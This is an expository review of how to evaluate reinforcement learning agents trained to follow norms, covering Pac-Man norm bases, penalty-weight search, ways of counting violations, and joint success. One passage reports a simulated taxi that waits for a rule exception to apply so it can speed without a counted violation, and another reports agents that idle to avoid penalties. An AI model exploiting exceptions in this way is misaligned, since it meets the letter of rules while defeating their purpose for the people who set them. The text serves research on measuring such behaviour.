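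Penalties can also stop an agent from doing its task. In NormGym, Li and colleagues gave DQN agents 10 points for each advance towards the goal and took away 20 for each norm violation and 5 for each collision. Without these penalties, one version of the agent completed the task in 100% of test episodes on a familiar layout and achieved joint success in 6.7%. With them, it completed the task in only 10.7% and achieved joint success in 8.0%. The experiment removed both penalties at once, so it can't show which one lowered task completion. NormGym is also a hard case because its agents have to discover the norm.

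### How the search works

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler treated the penalty weights as settings for an optimiser to find. They ran 100 trials for each norm base, and each trial went as follows:

1. The optimiser proposes a weight between 50 and 5,000 for each norm.
2. Five agents train from scratch with those weights, for the full number of steps chosen earlier for that norm base.
3. Each agent plays 1,000 test games.
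4. The average score and violation counts of the five agents go into a single selection score, ζ.
5. The optimiser uses all the results so far to propose the next weights, favouring values that resemble the better trials.

The weights with the highest ζ win. With S as the average score per game, the formula is

ζ = S / S_max + Σᵢ b^w(i) · Cᵢ, where Cᵢ = (Mᵢ − vᵢ) / Mᵢ.

S_max is the highest possible score, 1,795 in this maze. Cᵢ is the normalised compliance with norm i, calculated from the violation count vᵢ and the largest number of violations possible in one game, Mᵢ. It is 1 for an agent that never breaks the norm and 0 for one that breaks it at every opportunity. The rank w(i) is a whole number, higher for more important norms, and two norms can share a rank. The number b, at least 1, sets how much more each rank counts than the one below it. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler used b = 10.

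For Vegan, M is 4, because Pac-Man can eat two ghosts after each of two power pellets. The norm-blind DQN agent gets 0.83 for its score and 0.72 for compliance, so its ζ is 1.55. The Vegan agent gets 0.48 and 9.98, so its ζ is 10.46. At b = 10, eating 0.01 fewer ghosts per game raises ζ as much as scoring 45 more points.

### What b does

The penalty weights shape what an agent learns, while b only affects which trained agents count as best. HungryVegetarian shows how much this matters. The hungry norm has rank 2 and the vegetarian norm rank 1, so at b = 10 their compliance counts 100 times and 10 times as much as the normalised score. Pac-Man can eat the orange ghost at most twice per game. One more missed deadline per hundred games therefore lowers ζ as much as eating

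0.02 · b

more orange ghosts per game. That is 0.2 ghosts at b = 10 and a whole ghost at b = 50.

Once b is large enough, the ranking becomes strict, and no improvement on a lower norm can make up for any loss on a higher one. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler give the example of a self-driving car whose top norm is to avoid collisions. Under a strict ranking, the car never leaves the garage, because any journey carries some risk of a collision.

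To test the choice of b, they recalculated ζ for the HungryVegetarian trials at many values of b to see which weights would have been chosen, which required no new training. Raising b only marginally improved compliance with the hungry norm and made compliance with the vegetarian norm much worse. The score rose because Pac-Man ate more ghosts. Lowering b greatly improved vegetarian compliance but led to slightly more missed deadlines.

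The analysis is limited because the optimiser used b = 10 throughout the search, so it concentrated on weights that scored well at that value. A search run at b = 3 might have found better weights for b = 3. Since b expresses a judgement about how much one norm is worth in terms of another, researchers should fix it before the search and use the same value for every method they tune.

### What the search costs

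A hundred trials of five agents each make 500 training runs per norm base. For Vegan, each run takes 2.5 million environment steps, so the total is 1.25 billion, although the reported training budget is only 2.5 million. The table shows the same calculation for every norm base, with steps converted to core-hours at a rate of 5 core-hours per 20 million steps.

| Norm base | Algorithm used in the search | Steps per agent (million) | Steps in the search (billion) | Core-hours |
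|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | DQN | 2.5 | 1.25 | 313 |
| Vegetarian | DQN | 10 | 5 | 1,250 |
| Hungry | PPO | 10 | 5 | 1,250 |
| HungryVegan | PPO | 20 | 10 | 2,500 |
| HungryVegetarian | DQN | 20 | 10 | 2,500 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | PPO | 20 | 10 | 2,500 |

The total is about 41 billion steps and 10,300 core-hours, or 14 months on a single core. The trials can run in parallel, so a university cluster can finish them in days. However, a rival method tried with only a few hand-picked settings has not had the same chance to do well.

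A full search also increases the number of steps an agent must play before retraining for a new norm takes less effort than planning. For Vegan, that number rises from about 42,000 to about 21 million.

A hundred trials may be more than the task needs. Vegan has only one weight to tune, and a wide range of values works about equally well, so a handful of trials might have been enough. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, Omi, Bae and colleagues (2026) ran up to 200 trials for each pairing of algorithm and dataset, using agents that learn from fixed datasets instead of by playing. On continuous-control tasks such as simulated robots, most of the improvement came within the first 25 to 50 trials, but the ranking of the algorithms took longer to settle. A search that is long enough to find a good agent can therefore still be too short to show which method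 is better.

### Deriving the weights instead

For small environments, weights can come from a calculation instead of a search. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan published such a method in 2025. It treats each norm as a separate objective and asks the user only for an order of priority. An algorithm called convex hull value iteration works out every policy that would be optimal under some combination of weights. From these, the method picks the policy that best respects the priorities. It then finds the smallest weights that make this policy the best one, by solving

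minimise r₁ + … + r_N, subject to w · V* ≥ w · V + ε for every other policy.

Here w contains the penalty weights r₁ to r_N, followed by a 1 for the task. V* contains the chosen policy's expected value on each norm and on the task, V contains the corresponding values for a rival policy, and ε is a small positive margin.

In one test on the merchant game, the merchant must reach the market before sunset and, less importantly, avoid dangerous areas, but every route passes through one. The derived weights were 15.5 for the deadline and 57.5 for the danger. The more important norm has the smaller penalty, so readers can't infer priorities from the size of the weights.

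That calculation took about 2.5 hours on one core. The original paper gives 256 GB of memory only as an upper limit, and the other cases ran on a machine with 16 GB, although the 2026 Pac-Man paper describes the calculation as needing up to 256 GB for two norms. The main obstacle is that the number of policies to consider can rise exponentially with the number of states, and each norm's automaton multiplies the states. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler judged the method infeasible for Pac-Man. Value iteration in its usual form also requires knowing the probability of every transition in advance, which NRB training does not.

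The derived weights can be compared with the older ones, which were chosen by trial and error. In the 2024 paper that introduced NRBs, the merchant lost 5 points for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over its goods when attacked. The algorithm later produced sufficient weights of 2.9 and 67.7. For the ban on cutting wood, the hand-picked weight was 100 and the derived one 88.1. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler also ran their own search on the merchant game and arrived at different weights but the same policy. So where both approaches are possible, the search does not make the agent behave worse, but it does not guarantee that the weights are minimal or the policy optimal.

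### Why the winning trial looks too good

Each trial's ζ is estimated from only five agents, so it depends partly on luck. The trial with the highest ζ probably had both good weights and good luck. If all 100 combinations were equally good and their results varied independently, the highest of the 100 averages would be about 2.5 standard errors above the true value. With five agents per average, that is 2.5 ÷ √5, or about 1.1, standard deviations of single-agent results. Picking the best of several finished runs produces the same kind of bias.

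The gap between performance on tuning seeds and on new seeds can be large. Eimer, Lindauer and Raileanu (2023), in *Hyperparameters in Reinforcement Learning and How To Tune Them*, tuned PPO on Acrobot, where the agent swings up a jointed pendulum. Settings that one optimiser had tuned on a single random seed averaged 71 during tuning and 341 on new seeds, where lower is better.

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler avoided this bias by discarding the agents from the search. They trained 20 new agents with the winning weights, tested each on 10,000 games, and reported those results. *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) recommends such a two-stage procedure as a reasonable starting point that is much better than tuning by hand.

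Retraining gives fair figures for the selected weights, but it can't correct a poor choice of weights. HungryVegetarian seems to be an example. The paper also reports DQN agents trained with an alternative set of weights. These agents missed the deadline in 7.8% of games, compared with 17.3% for the selected weights, and ate the orange ghost 0.05 times per game instead of 0.21. Their win rate was the same and their score was 41 points lower. At b = 10, ζ is about 102.6 for the alternative weights and about 92.4 for the selected ones. Either the search never tried the better weights, or it ranked them lower based on five agents. With PPO, the selected weights do slightly better.

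Training more agents per trial would make such mistakes less common. *The Cross-environment Hyperparameter Setting Benchmark for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) simulated 10,000 experiments and found that their conclusions varied more when researchers chose settings based on three runs each than on 100. Researchers can use less computation by retraining only the best five or ten combinations with new agents, choosing between them, and then training a final set for the reported figures.

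### Giving rival methods an equal tuning budget

Eimer and colleagues recommend giving a new method and its baselines the same tuning budget, and retuning any baseline if nobody recorded how its settings were chosen. Budgets can differ widely. The published settings of one algorithm they used as a baseline had taken 810 training runs to find, while their own optimisers were given 16 or 64 runs.

Giving each agent the same number of trials is fair only if the trials take about the same time. OFTEN-DEEPRL calls a planner during training, so 100 of its trials would take much longer than 100 NRB trials. As with training budgets, researchers can match the tuning by steps or by computing time, and should report both. The count should include informal work, such as the hand-set weights and 12 trials per norm base that Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler used to choose their training budgets.

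Every algorithm also needs its own search for penalty weights. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler searched with the better algorithm for each norm base, then used the same weights for the other algorithm. On HungryVegan, DQN therefore trained with weights chosen for PPO. It ate only 0.09 ghosts per game, as one would expect if the vegan penalty was too large for DQN. Its many missed deadlines may therefore be due to the weights as much as to the algorithm or the number of steps.

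Tuning can change which method ranks first. When Omi and colleagues compared published settings with their own tuned ones on 49 datasets, the algorithm IQL overtook BCQ. Across their full search, results varied more between settings than between random seeds in 92% of cases, so running more seeds can't make up for a poor search. A paper can show how far its conclusion depends on tuning by reporting the best result after 10, 25, 50 and 100 trials for every method. The search log already contains these figures, although they are also biased towards lucky trials.

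### Methods with nothing to tune

Neither the normative supervisor nor the basic form of a policy fix has penalty weights. Supporters of these methods can fairly object that the methods cannot use an equal tuning budget, and that giving them one obscures the fact that they work without tuning. Someone who needs a compliant agent quickly may care more about avoiding tuning than about a difference of a few hundredths of a violation.

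However, few methods are free of settings. A policy fix has a plan length and a window size, and the softer form that Adam and Eiter used for Pac-Man also requires weighing violations against the agent's preferences. The underlying norm-blind agent has a learning rate and a network size. An author who corrects a hand-written model of the ghosts after seeing Pac-Man break a rule in a test is also tuning, even though no optimiser records it.

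Penalties that adjust themselves during training reduce the work without removing it. The user sets a limit d on the average number of violations, and after each round of training the penalty λ changes to

max(λ + η · (J − d), 0),

where J is the current average and η is a step size. The penalty rises while the agent exceeds the limit and falls when it is below. Ramirez and colleagues found this much easier to tune than a fixed penalty on a classification task, where it met the target across a wide range of step sizes and no fixed penalty they tried did. Reinforcement learning may be less forgiving. The documentation of OmniSafe, a software library for safe reinforcement learning, warns in *Lagrangian Methods* that users often have to set η and the starting penalty by hand, and that results are sensitive to both.

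A comparison can address the objection by testing every method twice, once with no tuning and once with the full tuning budget. For the untuned test, researchers would need to fix a rule in advance for setting an NRB's weights, such as five times the most points a single violation can earn. This rule gives a weight of 1,000 for the vegan norm. It gives no obvious weight for the hungry norm, because the violation is failing to eat a ghost, which earns no points.

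## Defining and counting a norm violation

Both the search for penalty weights and the final comparison of agents depend on counting violations. Papers on norm-aware agents count them in several ways, and the choice can change which agent looks more compliant.

### Per game, per share of games, per opportunity

Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler report the average number of violations per game, so a Vegan Pac-Man that eats three ghosts in one game adds three violations to the total. *NormAct* (2026), which tests whether embodied agents follow unstated social norms, marks each scenario as compliant or not, so one violation has the same effect as five. Li and colleagues' joint success measure is just as strict. A third option is to divide the number of violations by the number of times the agent could have broken the norm.

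Readers can only roughly convert violations per game into the share of games with a violation. If an agent commits v violations per game on average, and at most M in any one game, the share lies between v/M and v (or 100%, if v is above 1). The Vegan DQN agent ate 0.0089 ghosts per game and could have eaten at most four in a game, so it broke the norm in 0.2% to 0.9% of games. For the norm-blind DQN agent, which ate 3.7 ghosts per game, the share is between 93% and 100%. An agent that went from eating four ghosts in every game to eating one would show no improvement in the share. The count therefore suits norms where each violation does separate harm, and the share suits cases where a single violation spoils the whole episode.

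Adding up violations of different norms does not give a meaningful total. Pac-Man can break the vegan norm four times in a game but the hungry norm only once. Under HungryVegan, the PPO agents missed the deadline 0.0362 times per game and ate 1.0319 ghosts, while the DQN agents missed it 0.4060 times and ate 0.0933. The totals are 1.07 for PPO and 0.50 for DQN, which makes DQN look twice as compliant. If each count is first divided by its maximum, the totals are 0.29 and 0.43, and PPO looks more compliant. This second sum is no more objective, since it treats one missed deadline as being as bad as four eaten ghosts. A table should give each norm its own column, and any weighting should use a stated formula such as ζ.

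### Which opportunities to count

Under HungryPenaltyVegan, the PPO agents ate a ghost and then failed to stop 0.0032 times per game. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler describe this as 0.08% of all possible times, which is 0.0032 divided by the four ghosts that Pac-Man could eat. But these agents ate only 1.0987 ghosts per game, so the duty to stop arose only 1.0987 times. The failure rate on those occasions was

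0.0032 ÷ 1.0987 ≈ 0.3%,

almost four times as high.

Both rates are tiny here, but the gap between them widens when a duty seldom arises. Suppose an agent ate one ghost every hundred games and never stopped afterwards. It would break the duty on 0.25% of the possible occasions and on 100% of the actual ones. The number of actual occasions also determines how much evidence a count of zero failures provides. The DQN agents on the same norm base ate 0.86 ghosts per game over 200,000 test games, so they had about 172,000 occasions to stop and never failed to do so. An agent that never ate a ghost would also have zero failures, but its record would not show whether it had learned to stop.

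The choice of denominator can reverse a ranking. Under the Vegetarian norm, which forbids eating orange ghosts but permits eating blue ones, PPO ate fewer orange ghosts per game than DQN (0.0238 against 0.0528). But PPO also ate far fewer blue ghosts, so orange ghosts made up a larger share of the ghosts it ate (3.1% against 2.7%). Its lower count therefore comes from eating fewer ghosts overall, not from avoiding orange ghosts more selectively.

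The hungry norm is tested only in games where Pac-Man either eats a ghost in time or reaches 100 points without eating one. The HungryVegan DQN agents broke the norm in 41% of games and ate a ghost in at most 9%. The remaining half ended before the score reached 100. These agents therefore broke the norm in at least 81% of tested games. The norm-blind DQN agents broke it in 65% of all games. They won 84% of their games, and a won game always tests the norm, so they broke it in at most 77% of tested games. The HungryVegan agents thus broke the norm less often per game than agents trained without any norm, but more often per tested game.

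For some norms, it isn't obvious what to divide the number of violations by. Under the vegan norm, which forbids Pac-Man from eating ghosts, an opportunity for a violation could be a scared ghost within reach or a power pellet eaten. Pac-Man's behavior affects how often both occur. If it wins without touching the power pellets, no ghost ever becomes edible. Papers should therefore report the number of opportunities alongside the number of violations, not only the ratio.

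### One violation or several

An NRB's automaton resets after each violation so that it can detect the next one, and the state it should return to depends on the norm. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler return it to its initial state for achievement obligations and for obligations that apply only at a single moment. For a maintenance obligation, they return it to the state it was in just before the violation, because the norm is still in force.

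When a norm has a trigger, the count depends on which state the automaton returns to after a violation. Suppose a rule says that Pac-Man, after eating a power pellet, must not eat the ghosts until they recover, and he eats two in quick succession. An automaton that goes back one state after the first ghost counts both violations. One that goes back to its initial state misses the second, because it can't register another violation until Pac-Man eats another power pellet.

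Eating a ghost takes an instant, but other violations last. A car might stay in the wrong lane for ten seconds, which is one violation if the monitor counts events and a hundred if it checks ten times a second. *Modeling and Testing Multi-Agent Traffic Rules within Interactive Behavior Planning* (2020) notes that an early way of attaching penalties to automata could not distinguish violations penalized once from those whose penalty grows over time. Its own automata reset after each violation, so a driver who overtakes on the wrong side three times is penalized three times. For violations that last, a comparison needs either a rule for when one ends and the next begins or a separate measure of duration.

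An agent can also break several norms with one action, and a yes-or-no flag does not record how many. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld, 2024) gives an example. The merchant must stay out of dangerous areas, and if bandits attack it in one, it must negotiate by handing over its goods. Its only route passes through a dangerous area, so whatever it does there breaks the first norm. Handing over the goods breaks only that norm, while fighting breaks both. An agent trained with the same penalty for any non-compliant action fought, since fighting let it keep its goods. When Neufeld used the number of broken norms to choose between otherwise equally non-compliant actions, the merchant handed over its goods.

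The same paper proves that its method minimises an "expected non-compliance count". Unlike an ordinary violation count, this measure counts each non-compliant step once, however many norms it breaks, and discounts later steps. With γ at 0.9, a violation 20 steps away counts 12% as much as an immediate one. An agent that is optimal by this measure can therefore commit more violations per episode than another agent.

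### When zero is not the ideal

The best violation count depends on the other norms in the norm base. The table gives the range for the 5 × 18 maze. The last column assumes that Pac-Man follows the stated priorities and has no bad luck with the ghosts.

| Norm base | Norm | Most violations per game | Ideal number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | Eat no ghost | 4 | 0 |
| Vegetarian | Eat no orange ghost | 2 | 0 |
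| Hungry | Eat a ghost before 100 points | 1 | 0 |
| HungryVegan | Eat a ghost before 100 points | 1 | 0 |
| | Eat no ghost | 4 | 1 |
| HungryVegetarian | Eat a ghost before 100 points | 1 | 0 |
| | Eat no orange ghost | 2 | 0 |
| HungryPenaltyVegan | Eat a ghost before 100 points | 1 | 0 |
| | Eat no ghost | 4 | 1 |
| | Stop after eating a ghost | 4 | 0 |

Under HungryVegan, the ideal is one vegan violation per game, because the higher-priority norm requires Pac-Man to eat a ghost by a deadline. PPO comes close, with 1.03 violations per game. DQN's 0.09 is further from the ideal because those agents rarely ate the required ghost. HungryVegetarian removes the conflict by letting Pac-Man meet the deadline with a blue ghost, so the ideal number of forbidden ghosts eaten returns to zero.

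An average near one could hide bad behaviour, because an agent that ate two ghosts in half its games and none in the rest would average exactly one. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler therefore also report "unnecessary violations". The PPO agents ate more than one ghost in 5.6% of games, and ate a ghost despite having missed the deadline in 1.6%. The figures for DQN were 0.4% and just under 1%. These figures can only be interpreted alongside the missed deadlines, because an agent that never eats a ghost commits no unnecessary violations.

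Conflicts between norms also make joint success useless. A HungryVegan Pac-Man that wins has passed 100 points, so it has either eaten a ghost or missed the deadline, and every agent's joint success is zero. A usable alternative would be the share of games that Pac-Man wins with exactly one ghost eaten, and eaten before the deadline.

Even when norms don't conflict, the best policy may include a deliberate violation. In one of Neufeld's maps, the merchant could either enter a second dangerous area or avoid it and later be forced through two more. The trained agent entered it. Someone who counted avoidable violations one step at a time would mark this as an error, although it led to fewer violations overall.

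### Violations that no move could prevent

A violation count mixes bad choices with situations where every available move breaks a norm. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues used logs to tell the two apart. Whenever their supervisor found no compliant move, it saved the possible moves and the positions of Pac-Man and the ghosts. In the "vegan" games, where Pac-Man must not eat ghosts, nearly all of these records showed it in a corridor or corner with a scared ghost on each side. Once in two thousand games, it was in a dead end with a ghost at the only exit.

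They then proved that no other trap exists. Two ghosts can block at most two directions, so Pac-Man always has a free direction when three or more are open. The proof assumes only two ghosts. With the four in Adam and Eiter's largest maze, Pac-Man could also be trapped at a junction.

"Unavoidable" here means unavoidable on the last move, since a player who looked further ahead might never have entered the corridor. In a first vegetarian test, where Pac-Man had to spare only the blue ghost, an agent trained on 100 games ate one blue ghost in 100 test games. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues then added a rule that kept Pac-Man out of risky cells when a ghost was near. But an agent trained on 250 games ate no blue ghost in 1,000 games, with or without that rule. They suggest that the better-trained agent had no reason to visit the dead end, which contained no food. Forced violations should therefore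 stay in the main count, because the method is partly responsible for the agent getting trapped. Reporting them separately as well helps to show whether an agent needs better choices or better foresight.

The first vegetarian test also revealed a kind of violation that the supervisor could not detect. Pac-Man and the blue ghost sometimes moved into a power pellet's cell at the same moment. The game made the ghost scared after Pac-Man's move but before resolving the collision, so Pac-Man ate the ghost. The ghost was not yet scared when the supervisor checked the move, so the supervisor did not forbid it. The supervisor could also make the opposite error by counting a move as eating a ghost that then turns away. To compare methods, researchers should use one monitor for all of them to count what happened in the game, rather than rely on each method's own records.

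Agents trained with penalties produce no such logs, but researchers can create them afterwards. Neufeld suggests switching the supervisor on only when a violation occurs and having it check every move available at that point. The same check would work on recorded test games from an NRB agent or a planner.

### Permissions and exceptions

In Pac-Man, the number of ghosts eaten no longer equals the number of violations when the norm base contains permissions. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues tested two norm bases in which a first violation unlocked a permission. In one, a Pac-Man that had eaten any ghost was permitted to eat all the others. Over 1,000 games, it committed 55 violations but ate 97 ghosts. In the other, a Pac-Man that had eaten a ghost was permitted to eat only others of the same colour, and it committed 57 violations and ate 68 ghosts.

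Failing to use a permission is not a violation, but it shows what an agent has learned. The Vegetarian DQN agents ate 1.90 blue ghosts per game, about as many as the norm-blind agents. The PPO agents ate only 0.73, which is closer to how vegans would behave. Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler think PPO probably had more trouble using its input features to tell the ghosts apart. The 1.17-ghost difference is worth 234 points, most of the 251-point gap between the two scores. A separate column for permitted acts lets readers see this, though a higher number there means more points without indicating better compliance.

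An agent can also bring about an exception to a norm on purpose. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this norm avoidance. A simulated taxi had to obey the speed limit, except when it was carrying a passenger in the evening and so counted as late. In a version where waiting without a passenger carried no penalty, the trained taxi waited for evening before it picked anyone up, then drove fast. It earned the highest possible reward and committed no violations, whether counted per game or per opportunity.

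To detect such behaviour, Alcaraz records two things at each step for each norm. C is −1 if the agent's conduct departs from the norm and 0 if it does not. D is −1 if an exception has suspended the norm and 0 otherwise. The violation signal is

V = min(0, C − D),

which is −1 only when the agent departs from a norm that is in force. Steps where C and D are both −1 show how often the agent relied on an exception. The agent counts as responsible for the exception if another available action would have made it less likely. Reliance on exceptions is not always a fault, since a Vegetarian Pac-Man that eats a blue ghost is doing what the permission allows. But two agents with zero violations are not equally compliant in spirit if one of them waited for the rule to lapse.

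### Violations during training and afterwards

The Pac-Man results above come from agents that had finished training. During training, an agent that learns from penalties has to break norms to discover the penalties. Scheutz and Little (2025) studied these violations at Tufts University's Human-Robot Interaction Lab in *Using Simple Deontic Constraints for Fast Norm-Conforming Reinforcement Learning*.

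The agents shop in a simulated supermarket. Before and after every action, twelve monitors check for violations such as shoplifting, colliding with other shoppers, blocking the exit and leaving a cart unattended. Each monitor has its own definition of a unique violation. In the simpler task, the agent only has to find the baskets on a grid of 19 × 23 cells. An ordinary Q-learning agent trained for 2,500 episodes of up to 100 steps. It received 1,000 points for reaching the baskets and lost 1 point on each other step, plus 50 points for each violation.

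Scheutz and Little then recorded 1,000 demonstrations by the trained agent and used them to restrict a new learner. In each cell the demonstrations covered, the learner could take only the actions they showed. This left it with a single action in 278 of the 349 cells that mattered. Averaged over 100 experiments, the restricted learner completed the task almost every time from the start, while the ordinary one needed about 1,500 episodes to do well. Scheutz and Little report that the restricted learner committed no violations during or after training. On a full shopping trip, an ordinary Q-learning agent could commit more than 50 per episode early in training.

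The contrast is not clean, because the figure of 50 comes from the full shopping trip and the restricted learner's training results come from the basket task. The graph behind that figure is also described as normalised by episode length, so it is unclear whether the unit is violations per episode or per step. The demonstrator had also learned by trial and error, so its violations belong in the total unless a compliant demonstrator, such as a human shopper, is already available. The guarantee assumes that every action has only one possible outcome. On a slippery floor, the learner could end up in a cell that no demonstration covered. Alcaraz adds that the method assumes the demonstrators never misbehave, and that it can't distinguish norms from convenient habits, such as taking the lift instead of the stairs.

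Whether training violations matter depends on where training takes place. In a simulator they harm nobody, and only the violations afterwards count. For a robot that learns in a real shop, the relevant figure is the total over its whole life:

total violations = violations in training + v × n,

where v is the violation count after training and n is the number of episodes it then completes. The Vegan DQN agent trained for 2.5 million steps, or roughly 25,000 games. Suppose it ate one ghost per game on average during that time. At its final rate of 0.0089, it would need about 2.8 million further games to eat as many again. For a shorter working life than that, a method that avoids violations while learning could be the better choice even if its final count were several times higher.

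Training curves can't replace either figure unless the paper explains how it made them. Alcaraz's taxi took at least 10% of its actions at random throughout training, so its curves include violations that the finished policy would not commit. Alcaraz therefore tested the finished policy in a separate run without random actions. When an agent keeps learning in use, training and use are no longer separate phases. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues suspected such learning when the Pac-Man that could eat freely after one violation committed 55 violations, compared with 43 ghosts eaten under the plain vegan rule. They thought the extra points had taught it to seek out ghosts, although a gap of that size in 1,000 games could also be chance. For such agents, researchers should report violations over successive blocks of episodes to show whether compliance is improving or worsening.

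## Reporting win rate, score and violations together

Even a careful count of violations covers only part of an agent's behaviour, so papers on Pac-Man usually report it alongside the win rate and average score. Each measure can mislead on its own, and the three together still leave some questions open.

### Few violations because little happens

In NormGym, penalties for violations and collisions kept DQN agents from completing most of their tasks. Li and colleagues ran that experiment, with and without the penalties, on two kinds of network. One (MLP) treats the map as a plain list of numbers, and the other (CNN) first looks for spatial patterns in it. The task has two goals, such as taking a seat and then leaving, and an agent that reaches only the first gets half the credit. Joint success requires both goals and no violation. These are the results on familiar layouts:

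| Network | Penalties | Task success | Joint success |
|---|---|---|---|
| MLP | No | 100.0% | 6.7% |
| MLP | Yes | 10.7% | 8.0% |
| CNN | No | 98.3% | 8.7% |
| CNN | Yes | 16.0% | 12.7% |

Each row covers 150 test episodes, so the MLP agents' gain in joint success is only two episodes, 12 instead of 10. With penalties, they waited on about 55% of their steps, and in 19% of episodes they did nothing but wait. Li and colleagues suggest that the agents were staying put to avoid penalized violations. On unfamiliar layouts, the penalties cut the MLP agents' task success from 23.7% to 3.0% and left joint success at 2.0%.

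The penalties barely changed the number of tasks the MLP agents completed without a violation. Without penalties, the agents completed all 150 episodes, 10 of them (7%) without a violation. With penalties, they completed at most 16 episodes, 12 of them (at least 75%) without a violation. Looking only at completed tasks would make the penalties seem very successful, because the compliance rate among those tasks rose more than tenfold.

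Robots can look safe for the same reason. Peng, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ManiGuard*, tested general-purpose robot models on household tasks such as picking one item out of densely packed tableware without knocking anything over. Three models without task-specific training looked 78% to 83% safe but completed less than 2% of the tasks. In half to four-fifths of the apparently safe trials, the arm never touched a relevant object. Peng and colleagues therefore split the overall rate in two:

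share of trials with a violation = share in which the robot engages × violation rate when it engages.

Training on safe demonstrations raised the share of trials in which a model called π0.5 engaged from 41% to 84%, and lowered its violation rate when engaged from 54% to 21%. Its overall violation rate fell only from 22.3% to 17.5%. For a related model, π0, the overall rate rose from 16.7% to 23.8%, even though it also violated the rules less often when engaged. If a paper reported only the overall rate, the training would appear to have made π0 less safe. In Pac-Man, the equivalent of engagement is the number of opportunities to break a norm.

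Failing early also keeps the violation count low. Luo, Zhang and colleagues (2026) warn about this in *SafeStage*, where robots can fail before they reach the dangerous part of a task. The HungryVegan DQN agents ate only 0.09 ghosts per game, but they won just 18% of their games and scored 44 points on average.

### Winning by breaking the rules

A win rate doesn't show how often an agent violated norms. The norm-blind DQN agents won 84% of their games while eating 3.7 ghosts per game. Among methods meant to enforce the vegan rule, Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler list OFTEN-DEEPRL at 89% wins and the policy fix at 88%, but the policy fix had about three times as many violations, 0.19 per game against 0.06.

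Luo and colleagues call the robot version of this "unsafe success". In one of their tasks, a robot has to put a coffee can on a plate while a bottle rests on the can. If the robot just moves the can, the bottle falls, but an ordinary goal checker still records a success because the can reaches the plate. Peng and colleagues found that 6% to 21% of successful trials broke a safety rule, depending on the fine-tuned model. Two of those models completed almost the same share of tasks (32.0% and 31.8%) but had violations in 23.8% and 17.5% of trials.

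The win rate also ignores partial progress and speed. It treats a Pac-Man that dies with one pellet left the same as one that dies on its third move, and a win in 60 steps the same as a win in 300. The score distinguishes these cases, but it also has a problem.

### The score pays for the forbidden act

Eating a ghost earns 200 points in the game, but the vegan rule forbids it. The difference in score between a compliant agent and a norm-blind one therefore partly reflects how many ghosts each ate.

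One remedy is to compare each score with the highest score that the norm base allows. In the 5 × 18 maze, that ceiling is 995 points without any ghosts. If the norms let Pac-Man eat g ghosts, it rises to

995 + 200g.

The maximum score is therefore 1,795 for a norm-blind Pac-Man, which can eat four ghosts, and 995 under Vegan. Under Vegetarian, Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost twice, which gives 1,395. Under HungryVegan, it must eat exactly one ghost, which gives 1,195. Even excellent play will usually fall short of these maximums.

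*Reinforcement Learning Guided by Provable Normative Compliance* (2022) gives the maximum score Pac-Man can reach without eating the ghost in a miniature maze with 11 pellets and one ghost: 110 + 500 − 11 = 599.

The other remedy is to subtract the points earned from ghosts:

ghost-free score = average score − 200 × average number of ghosts eaten.

The table applies both remedies to the results of Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler.

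| Agent | Score | Ceiling | Share of ceiling | Ghosts eaten per game | Ghost-free score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Norm-blind, DQN | 1,490 | 1,795 | 83% | 3.71 | 748 |
| Norm-blind, PPO | 1,498 | 1,795 | 83% | 3.64 | 770 |
| Vegan, DQN | 869 | 995 | 87% | 0.009 | 867 |
| Vegan, PPO | 839 | 995 | 84% | 0.005 | 838 |
| Vegetarian, DQN | 1,214 | 1,395 | 87% | 1.96 | 822 |
| Vegetarian, PPO | 963 | 1,395 | 69% | 0.76 | 812 |
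| HungryVegan, PPO | 909 | 1,195 | 76% | 1.03 | 702 |

The norm-blind DQN agent scores 621 points more than the Vegan agent, but 119 points less when points for eating ghosts are excluded, so the compliant agent plays the rest of the game better. The Vegan agent won 93.1% of its games and the DQN agent won 84.2%. Since a win is worth 1,000 points more than a loss, this difference accounts for about 89 of the 119 points if every game ends in a win or a loss. The other 30 come from food and steps.

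The ghost-free score shows that obeying the vegan rule did not make Pac-Man worse at clearing the maze. It does not show that the norm-blind agent is a poor player. That agent learned in a game that rewards hunting ghosts, and its ghost-free score is lowered by the steps and risks of each hunt but excludes the points for the catch. The two agents also had different training budgets.

The two remedies measure different things, as the Vegetarian agents show. PPO reached 69% of its ceiling and DQN 87%, but their ghost-free scores differ by only 10 points. PPO cleared the maze about as well as DQN but left permitted points uncollected. Subtracting only the points for forbidden ghosts keeps the permitted points in the score. Under the Vegetarian rules, that gives about 1,203 for the Vegetarian DQN agent and 1,119 for the norm-blind one.

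Forbidden ghosts inflate a score reported as a share of the ceiling, but not the ghost-free score. The norm-blind DQN agent would score 150% of the Vegan ceiling of 995. A few violations would be harder to notice, because their points could make up for poor play elsewhere and leave the total at a plausible 90%.

Readers can calculate a ghost-free score only if the paper reports how many ghosts the agent ate. Under Vegan, the violation count is that number. Under Vegetarian, it includes only the orange ghosts, so readers cannot calculate ghost-free scores for OFTEN-DEEPRL and the policy fix from the published comparison, which gives only wins, score and violations.

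### Joint success

Joint success answers the question that a user is most likely to ask, namely how often the agent does its job without breaking a rule. In symbols,

J = (1/N) · Σᵢ Sᵢ(1 − Vᵢ),

where N is the number of test episodes, Sᵢ is 1 if the agent completes episode i and 0 otherwise, and Vᵢ is 1 if it commits any violation in that episode. Other fields use the same measure under other names. *RT-Safe* (2026), a benchmark for agents that navigate in real time, calls it the safe success rate and requires the agent to reach its destination without a collision, a hazard or a traffic violation. Luo and colleagues make it their main metric.

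Averages cannot replace joint success, the share of games an agent wins without breaking a norm, because they don't show whether the violations happened in games the agent won. Suppose two agents each win eight games out of ten and each break a norm in two, so their average win and violation rates are the same. If the first agent's violations all fall in games it lost, its joint success is 80%. If the second agent's all fall in games it won, its joint success is 60%.

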